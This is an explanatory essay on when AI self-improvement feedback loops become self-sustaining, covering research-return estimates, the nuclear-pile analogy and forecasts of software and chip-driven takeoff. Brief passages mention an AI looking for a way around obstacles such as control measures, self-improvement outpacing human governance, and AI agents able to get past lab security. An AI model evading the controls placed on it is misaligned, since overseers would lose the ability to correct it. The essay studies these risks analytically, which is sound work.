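# Forms of criticality in AI feedback loops, and how they differ in speed and reach

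## What it takes for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building their successors, including writing code, running experiments and helping to design computer chips. A better system can take on more of this work, so progress feeds back on itself. Criticality is the point at which the combined feedback is just strong enough to hold the growth rate of AI progress steady while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Stronger feedback produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without any increase in those inputs. If the feedback is too weak, each advance helps a little with the next, but the effect fades. The term comes from nuclear engineering, where it describes a chain reaction that just keeps itself going.

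### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people have since questioned whether an explosion is certain to follow.

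We can't infer from a machine's ability to design a better one how much better the new machine will be, or how much work the next improvement will take. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in the designers' intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design. Without it, the gains may shrink toward zero. If a gain of 10 points led to a gain of only 5 in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

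Economists' standard reason to expect something like this is that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Good's argument. Each idea can be found only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists some that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. Yudkowsky describes the extreme version, without endorsing it, in which most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. Millions of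 copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then get only logarithmically more done than one, and building them would not be worth the money.

Better designers speed up progress and harder problems slow it down, so the dispute is about which effect grows faster.

### Four feedback loops

AI can improve AI through three feedback loops, according to *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and other software, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the work that companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do today, improving chip designs and manufacturing methods so that each chip delivers more computing power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, factories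 and power supply, so that more AI labour can run.

Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better AI raises revenue or output, and this pays for more chips, data and research. The loop can run through a whole country's output or a single AI company's sales, and they consider it self-evident that it already operates at the company level.

Which inputs count as "outside" depends on the feedback loop. Chips are outside the software loop, so the question there is whether progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of them. When the chip-production loop is included, chips are no longer an outside input, because the process makes them.

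### The research equation

The mathematics uses elasticity, a concept from economics that means the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and its rate of progress rises by 0.6 per cent, the elasticity is 0.6. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, it is the exponent of a power law, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5.

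A feedback loop is a chain of such links, and its strength is the product of the links' elasticities. Suppose that improving algorithms by 1 per cent makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up research on algorithms by 0.5 per cent. The loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When several loops act on the same quantity, their strengths add.

The quantity that matters for the software loop is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. To give an idea of the scale, Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is to say that efficiency on that measure rose 700-fold. Write $A$ for efficiency and $E$ for research effort. Most recent models then start from an equation that the economist Charles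 Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves, and $\delta$ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling effort doubles progress. Below 1, it less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each further 1 per cent of improvement takes the same effort if $\beta$ is zero, and more effort than the last if $\beta$ is above zero.

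Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as $A$ rises, so they cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a rising population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

Full automation changes what $E$ is. Once AI does all the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. If each one needs half as much computing power, the same chips run twice as many. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, $E = kA$, and the equation turns into

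$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \, A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ collects the constants. The growth rate is now $c A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and everything hangs on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The usual way to put this is as a ratio, the research return $r = \lambda/\beta$. When $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises: progress goes on, but more slowly than any exponential. When $r$ is exactly 1, the extra AI researchers just make up for the harder ideas, and growth is steady and exponential. This is criticality for a fully automated software loop. When $r$ is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates for as long as $r$ stays there.

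The step $E = kA$ is sound where research makes AI cheaper to run, but less certain where research makes AI more capable. It then requires the "effective number" of researchers to grow in proportion, an assumption that Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. Tadepalli finds it implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concludes that a model of this type describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

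In terms of loop strength, efficiency acts on its own rate of improvement in two ways: directly, with elasticity $1-\beta$, and through the number of AI researchers, with elasticity $\lambda$. The sum passes 1 exactly when $\lambda$ passes $\beta$. (Readers who go to the sources should know that Ord uses the letter $r$ for this sum, $1+\lambda-\beta$. It crosses 1 at the same place as $\lambda/\beta$, but otherwise the two numbers differ.)

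$r$ is also the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, because growth can hold steady only if $E^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which means that $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$ in percentage terms. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example in which 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. That adds 2 units, so the inputs grow by 1 per cent. If the inputs double to 400 and output also doubles, to 40, the new input is 4 units, which is still 1 per cent. If output instead quadruples to 80, the new input is 8 units, or 2 per cent, and at 800 units of input and 320 of output, growth reaches 4 per cent. In this second case, output doubles twice for each doubling of input, so $r$ is 2.

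Human population growth is a slow historical example of acceleration that sustained itself. Larger populations found better ways to farm, and the extra food supported further growth. By Forethought's figures, world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

Forethought also adds the $r$ values of separate loops. A software loop with an $r$ of 0.7 and a chip loop with an $r$ of 0.5 would each slow down on their own, but together they would accelerate because their combined $r$ is 1.2.

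### A worked example

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. With $r = 2$, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the growth rate varies with $A^{0.5}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the second takes about 8.5 months. With $r = 0.7$, $\beta$ is about 1.43 and the exponent is about $-0.43$, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the second takes about 16 months.

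| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10th doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 0.5 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 53 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

In the $r = 2$ column, the doubling times shrink fast enough that an endless series of them adds up to a finite total of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. At $r = 0.7$ the total time has no limit and efficiency has no ceiling, so progress continues indefinitely at a falling percentage rate. Chan and colleagues also sum a series of shrinking doubling times, using measured values instead of round ones, to work out how soon progress might run at ten times its present pace.

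### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky applied the idea of a chain reaction to AI in a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and discussed it at greater length in 2013. Both times he described the first human-made critical reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team set off in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

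When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of further fissions that one fission directly causes. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, stays level if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached $k = 1.0006$, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

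Two minutes is slow for a nuclear process because a small minority of the neutrons are delayed. Nearly all neutrons are released at the moment of fission, and engineers call these prompt. About 0.6 per cent come later, as the fragments of the split atoms decay. On prompt neutrons alone, the Chicago pile had a $k$ of 0.9946, below the threshold of 1, so the reaction could not grow faster than the delayed neutrons arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given the pile the same $k$ of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the margin between a working reactor and an exploding one at about 0.65 per cent.

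For AI, the distinction depends on which loops are needed to reach the threshold. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories. An AI industry that passes the threshold only with the help of new chips, factories or revenue would be like the Chicago pile. It would also accelerate, but at the speed of construction and investment. The pace therefore depends as much on generation time, the time one trip round a loop takes, as on the strength of the feedback. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) applies the same mechanism to governance. He argues that self-improvement stays governable only while delays keep it slow enough for human institutions to act, and that those delays are wearing away.

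The comparison fails because the two systems grow differently above their thresholds. A pile's $k$ depends on the uranium, the graphite and the position of the control rods, and hardly at all on the number of neutrons, so above the threshold the neutrons grow exponentially, by a constant percentage per second. In the research equation, $A$ also sets its own growth rate, so above the threshold the percentage itself rises. An AI loop at $r = 1$ already grows at a constant percentage rate, like a reactor somewhat above $k = 1$, whereas a reactor at $k = 1$ holds its power constant.

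Yudkowsky made only modest claims for the comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear pile, and in a 2013 footnote he says he intends no argument by analogy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he observes that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so self-improvement will not follow the smooth, calculable curve of a uranium pile. He adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that uranium does not push a control rod back out, whereas an AI may well look for a way around an obstacle. Perhaps the biggest difference is that Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, while no one can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

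His three scenarios from the same paper are still useful labels: an intelligence "fizzle" ($k$ below 1), "combustion" ($k$ slightly above 1) and "explosion" (prompt $k$ far above 1). They put strength and speed on a single scale, as he concedes, but a strong loop can be slow.

### Automation, speed-ups and infinities

Fully automating AI research is not enough for criticality. A fully automated loop with an $r$ of 0.7 slows down, as the table shows. People often conflate full automation with criticality, as Good in effect did.

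It may not be necessary either. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another. AI can do some share of them, and people must do the rest. Each 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology shrinks the human-only share by $\mu$ per cent and raises what a unit of computing power gets done on the automated tasks by $\eta$ per cent. The human-only share never reaches zero. Even so, progress accelerates without limit in this model if two returns both exceed 1:

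$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Here $r_E$ is the return for efficiency, $r_C$ is the return for capability, and $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. When both improve fast enough, the same human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and get more done on each. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, halving the human-only share quadruples the most research that their work can support. On this account, progress can keep accelerating without full automation if tasks are automated quickly enough.

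A one-time speed-up does not make a loop critical. Suppose AI tools triple what every researcher gets done and then stop improving. With $\lambda = 1$, the growth rate triples at once and then declines as it did before, because ideas still get harder to find. Under full automation, the constant $c$ sets the starting pace, and $r$ determines only whether it then rises or falls. If the first doubling in the loop with an $r$ of 0.7 takes 1 month instead of 12, the loop completes ten doublings in about four and a half years, while a critical loop with 12-month doublings needs ten years. But it needs 91 years to complete twenty doublings, compared with 20 for the critical loop. A loop below the threshold can therefore transform the world for some years before it fades. Rapid progress today also does not show that any loop is critical, because the workforce and computing power of AI companies are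 growing at the same time, and criticality is defined by what would happen if they stopped growing.

In the $r = 2$ example, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. Growth of this type is called singular. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for singular growth, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months or less. Tadepalli uses "software intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration, which in his model always ends in a singularity.

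Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. In the example, the twentieth doubling would last about twelve hours, which is too short to train and test a new model. Chan and colleagues say that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 because computation and physics set limits. The singularity is better read as a sign that the equation will stop applying before then, possibly after very large gains. Growth can also be super-exponential, eventually overtaking every exponential, without ever reaching infinity. Ord shows that this becomes the normal case once each trip round the loop has a minimum duration.

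### Where one acceleration can differ from another

Two loops that are both past the threshold may have little else in common. Forethought describes AI capability as a curve over time, driven at first by people and later by AI, and identifies five features of it. Suddenness is how long the handover from people to AI takes. Forethought measures it from the point when 1 per cent more AI labour adds a tenth as much to the pace of progress as 1 per cent more human labour does, until it adds nine tenths as much. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the handover could take anywhere from months to decades. The initial speed-up is how much faster progress is just after the handover than just before it, and Forethought considers factors as different as 2 and 100 possible. In what it calls a rough note for discussion, Forethought expects the software loop to change most sharply on both measures, followed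 by chip technology and then chip production.

Whether AI-driven progress keeps accelerating after the handover depends on $r$. The value of $r$ at the start does not determine the peak growth rate or the plateau, which is the level at which progress meets effective physical limits. For example, a loop with an $r$ of 2 that runs out of possible improvements after three doublings leaves AI eight times as efficient as before, while a loop with an $r$ of 1.1 and room for twenty doublings leaves it about a million times as efficient.

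## The view that better software alone is enough

Of the four feedback loops, only the software loop can run without anyone building anything physical. A new training method is code, and once it works, a laboratory can use it on every chip it already owns. Proponents of the view that this loop is enough imagine a company whose AI does all of its AI research while its stock of chips stays fixed. They claim that $r$ for this loop would then be above 1, so progress would accelerate.

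Forethought, which takes the idea very seriously, puts the chance that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. That figure leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, so the chance of this happening in practice is lower.

### Inferring the return from past progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so they infer $r$ from the record of human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is usually approximated by the number of researchers.

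The training needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every nine months. If research effort also doubled every nine months, $r$ was 1. If effort doubled once a year, $r$ was about 1.3, and if it doubled every six months, $r$ was about 0.7. The same efficiency gains can therefore put the loop on either side of the threshold, depending on how fast research effort grew.

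Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has made estimates of this kind for four fields, and Forethought reports them. The last column of the table follows from the research equation with $\lambda = 1$. A value below 1 in that column means that each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the one before.

| Field | Efficiency of | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
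|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (the ImageNet photo collection) | training | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Computer chess | running | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | running | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Problem solvers | running | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Three of the four values are above 1, but four fields is a small sample, the values differ by a factor of more than four, and none comes from language models. Forethought considers the ImageNet estimate the most relevant, presumably because it is the only one that concerns training a neural network.

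The table covers only efficiency, and Forethought says that counting gains in capability as well raises the estimate significantly. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and its supply is fixed in this scenario, which lowers the estimate. After corrections in both directions, Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrive at an $r$ of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for today. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. The best guess of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold, and because Davidson worked on both estimates, they don't count as independent support for each other.

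### Fixed chips and long training runs

Eth and Davidson identify two obstacles that a calculation from past growth rates can miss. The first is that improving algorithms often takes experiments that need a lot of computing power. A laboratory could run a million AI researchers and still have them waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson argue that there may be ways around this, and they treat it as a reason for a lower $r$ rather than an absolute barrier. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much such workarounds would help.

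The second obstacle is that training a new AI system from scratch takes months. A better training method does not improve the AI researchers until the laboratory has trained a model with it. If every training run always took three months, doubling times could not keep getting shorter for long.

Two things can soften this. Some improvements work on an existing model, such as further training on a particular skill or better use of computing power while the model answers. A gain in training efficiency can also shorten training. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time. But any part of the gain that a laboratory uses to shorten the run can't also be used to make the model more capable.

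The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has tested how much retraining slows takeoff, the climb from AI that can automate coding to AI far beyond human ability. Earlier versions of its model of AI progress let software improvements take effect at once. In August 2026 the group began to simulate the training runs explicitly. The model still produced a takeoff, but it was somewhat slower and less likely to be very fast.

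### How many years of progress would fit into one

If $r$ is above 1, progress would accelerate, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice much in the first year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the speed with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the modellers consider plausible. They put the chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one at about 20 per cent. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of additional chips, although in the simulation all the progress comes from software.

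These results depend on three inputs: how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over, the value of $r$, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The research equation alone shows how the first two interact. The table gives the number of years of ordinary software progress that would fit into the first year after automation if efficiency doubled every nine months before automation, $\lambda$ were 1 and software were still far from its limits.

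| Speed-up at the start | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 2 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.3 years | 6 years | 13 years | unlimited after 5 months |

If automation only doubles the pace of research at the start, even a strong feedback loop fits little more than three years of progress into one year. If automation speeds research up sixfold at the start, a loop well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, $r = 1$, can achieve the same. Someone who doubts that $r$ exceeds 1 could therefore still accept a forecast of three years of progress in one. With a sixfold initial speedup, fitting ten years of progress into one does require $r$ above 1.

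In the bottom right-hand corner, the equation reaches infinity in about five months, so the size of the explosion depends entirely on the third input, the limit on how far efficiency can improve. Davidson and Houlden know least about this input. They asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. When a reader objected that the simulation's range for these limits was too narrow, one of the two agreed. He replied that the range understates the uncertainty and that a wider one would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

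### Better judgement instead of more researchers

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) addresses the same question by focusing on what it calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of additional researchers working in parallel, which the AI Futures Project considers an unnatural unit.

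Better research judgement, or taste, matters most when chips are scarce, because it lets researchers learn more from the same number of experiments, whereas adding researchers increases demand for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, faster coding helps less and less as experiments use up the available computing power, and improving taste usually drives the fastest takeoffs.

The model has three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at the start. Later everyone relies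 on the AI's taste, and the average rises as fast as the AI improves.

The condition for acceleration looks much like the one for $r$. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the value that taste gets out of each. With fixed chips, the number of experiments stays the same, so effort rises only with taste. Suppose that taste grows with efficiency as $A^{m}$, where $m$ is the elasticity of taste with respect to efficiency. Putting this into the research equation, with $\lambda = 1$, gives

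$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \, A^{1+m-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is larger than $\beta$, in other words if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project describes the result by a number $b$, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before:

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m \, - \, 1}$$

When $b$ is below 1, better taste alone makes each doubling quicker than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. With the project's median parameters, $\beta/m$ is 0.315/0.248, or about 1.27, so $b$ is about 1.2 and each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. The corresponding return, $m/\beta$, is about 0.79. The group is well known for forecasting rapid AI progress, but its model does not accelerate through taste alone in the median case.

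The range around that median is wide. In 38 per cent of the simulations, successive doublings get faster. In 17 per cent, they speed up at least as much as in the project's previous model, built for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In that model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Within eight months, the group's central estimate had moved from one side of the threshold to the other, mainly because the group had changed its method for estimating how fast AI improves at research.

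Takeoff can still be fast with a $b$ of 1.2, because the full model also includes growth in computing power and some further gains from automated coding. The simulated takeoffs range from one that takes months to one that stalls until more chips arrive. In December 2025, with Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 43 per cent chance that it would follow within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own judgement. He raised the three-year figure mostly because the model leaves out the feedback loops from automating chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

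There is still little evidence on taste. The project estimates how fast AI taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. It also needs an estimate of how much taste varies among people, and Lifland now estimates that the best researchers get 4 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, up from 3.7. The model then extends this pattern beyond the human range, although no one has data on whether taste works that way. Under this assumption, an AI three times as far above the median as the best researcher would get 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

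Early evidence suggests that AI is closer to human research taste than the forecasters had thought. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, matched "expert humans" in preliminary results on P-Zero Research's research-taste tasks. Ahead of the full evaluation, Lifland raised his estimated rate of improvement in AI taste by about a tenth. However, the tasks have verifiable answers, while the value of a research direction often becomes clear only after years.

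### When the loop might close

The AI Futures Project forecasts when the takeoff will start by estimating the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The August 2026 update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the group's third member, gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down.

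The AI Futures Project now favours a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In Kokotajlo's median estimate, uplift is now 2, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028, counting from August 2026.

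Present uplift is hard to measure. A study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave estimates that averaged 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures.

Two other methods, one extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI can complete and the other AI companies' revenue, give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But all three methods depend on the forecasters' guesses about what level would count as an Automated Coder, and the project admits that its members may have subconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their existing beliefs. The project also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario, a looser check, and finds that the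 world has moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

None of these dates bears on whether the software loop is critical. They say only when AI might take over the coding.

### What it would look like from outside

If better software alone is enough, the acceleration would start inside one company or a few, because it requires both an AI that can do the research and enough chips to run it in large numbers, and few organisations have both. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect this form to concentrate power in one country or company, whereas an explosion that also needed chip production would spread across many countries and industries.

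Acceleration also widens a lead. In the table's case where research starts six times as fast and $r$ is 1.2, if a second laboratory automates its research three months after the first, the first laboratory's algorithms are already about 4 times as efficient when the second one starts. By the end of the first laboratory's first year, that ratio has grown to about 400, provided that neither laboratory copies the other or hits a ceiling. Copying could change this result greatly, because software is easier to steal than a chip factory, and the AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had security good enough to keep out current AI agents.

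A feedback loop driven by software alone would barely appear in the usual statistics. By assumption, the loop runs on existing chips, so chip shipments and factory construction could follow their old trends throughout. The data centres would not need more electricity either, since the same machines would be running better programs. The first signs would be inside the laboratories, in how long research projects take and how much of the work people still do. Outsiders would mostly find out when a company released a new model or chose to publish such figures.

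Laboratories already use models before releasing them. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. At today's pace, that delay hardly matters. In the example with a sixfold speed-up, however, the first doubling of efficiency also takes about six weeks, and later ones take less, so the public would be at least one doubling behind from the start.

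### Headcounts and past returns

The people who developed these estimates acknowledge their weaknesses. Forethought calls its account a rough research note, and Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on dates. The step most open to question is using headcount to measure research effort. The computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers. If part of the progress came from the extra computing power, dividing total progress by the growth in researchers alone overstates their contribution, and the resulting $r$ is too high for a laboratory where only labour increases.

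Forethought makes this correction for research on chips, where it assumes that human thought accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs and lowers its estimate from about 5 to about 3. The same correction would lower the ImageNet value from 1.4 to 0.84, below the threshold of 1. The right share for software may well be different, but a margin of 0.4 above the threshold still leaves little room for error in the inputs.

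Using headcount to measure research effort can also make the estimate of $r$ too low. If a growing field takes on less experienced people, effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

The AI Futures Project made a version of the headcount mistake. Its *AI 2027* model of when coding would be automated treated labour as the only input to software progress, and adding computing power for experiments pushed the forecast back by about a year. The model's builders also assumed, without noticing, that exponential progress does not get harder to sustain, so that if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. Correcting that assumption and lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding together pushed the forecast back another two years.

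The other assumption is that automated research will yield the same returns as human research did. It might yield more, because, as Lifland points out, a laboratory with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments, which human laboratories have had little reason to explore. It might also yield less, since real research has many more steps than any model includes, and a few that can't be sped up would be enough to delay the rest. Halstead allows for this by giving a 25 per cent chance that some such obstacle makes progress from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task take at least six months.

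More data on human researchers would not settle which of these is right. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little empirical evidence on takeoff speeds over the following year. He also wrote that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than parameter values.

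## The view that chips must improve as well

Forethought gives the software loop only even odds of sustaining acceleration alone. If that loop is too weak, progress could still accelerate once AI improves chips as well as software. Better chips run more AI researchers at once, who can work on software or on the next chips, and better software gets more research out of every chip. The two loops together can therefore pass the threshold for sustained acceleration even if each would slow down alone.

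Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill sort intelligence explosions by how much of the work AI has to take over before progress accelerates. A software explosion requires AI to do only the research at AI laboratories. An AI-technology explosion requires it to do the research at chip designers and equipment makers too, but people can still build the factories. A full-stack explosion requires AI and robots to do everything, including mining the raw materials and building and running the factories. Each type includes the one before it, since AI would keep improving software after it began to improve chips.

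They find several sequences plausible. In a gradual sequence, improvements in software and chip technology are too weak to cause an explosion, even together, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024, then speeds up. In a bumpy one, a software explosion fades after about a thousandfold improvement, and slower explosions follow later. In a rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that the next explosion starts before anyone notices a slowdown. They add that little strategic thought has gone into the gradual and bumpy sequences, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

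The type of explosion also affects who has a say in it. AI developers would still run an AI-technology explosion, but they would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the owners of those firms would have indirect power.

### Which work AI takes over first

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can use their own work to generate training data for automating it. The laboratories also have the strongest incentive to start there, because software improvements bring benefits soonest.

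Chip research is mostly thinking too, but specialists outside AI laboratories hold much of the knowledge and pass it from master to apprentice. The tasks are more varied than in software, and they are harder to check automatically because hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. Chip production requires physical work all along the supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

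Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would improve faster at first, because a new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it.

### The odds for each loop

The loops that AI will probably close last are also the ones Forethought thinks are most likely to be strong enough. The table's last column gives the odds that each loop is strong enough when combined with those above it.

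| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Accelerates alone | Accelerates with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | about 80% | about 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with a research return of about 3, which it reached by correcting an earlier figure of 5 for human thought. It doubles this to 6 because better chips let a laboratory both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones, and it assumes the two gains are equal. It then lowers the estimate to about 4 because researchers use up the easy improvements. It allows for a further reduction in deference to experts who think the present way of making chips is near its limits, but still expects a return comfortably above 1. The doubling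 is a large adjustment to base on one assumption, but without it the same adjustments would leave a return of about 2, still above the threshold of 1.

The argument for chip production relies on very little data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the return is 1 even if the robots don't improve, and any improvement raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it below 1, but Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

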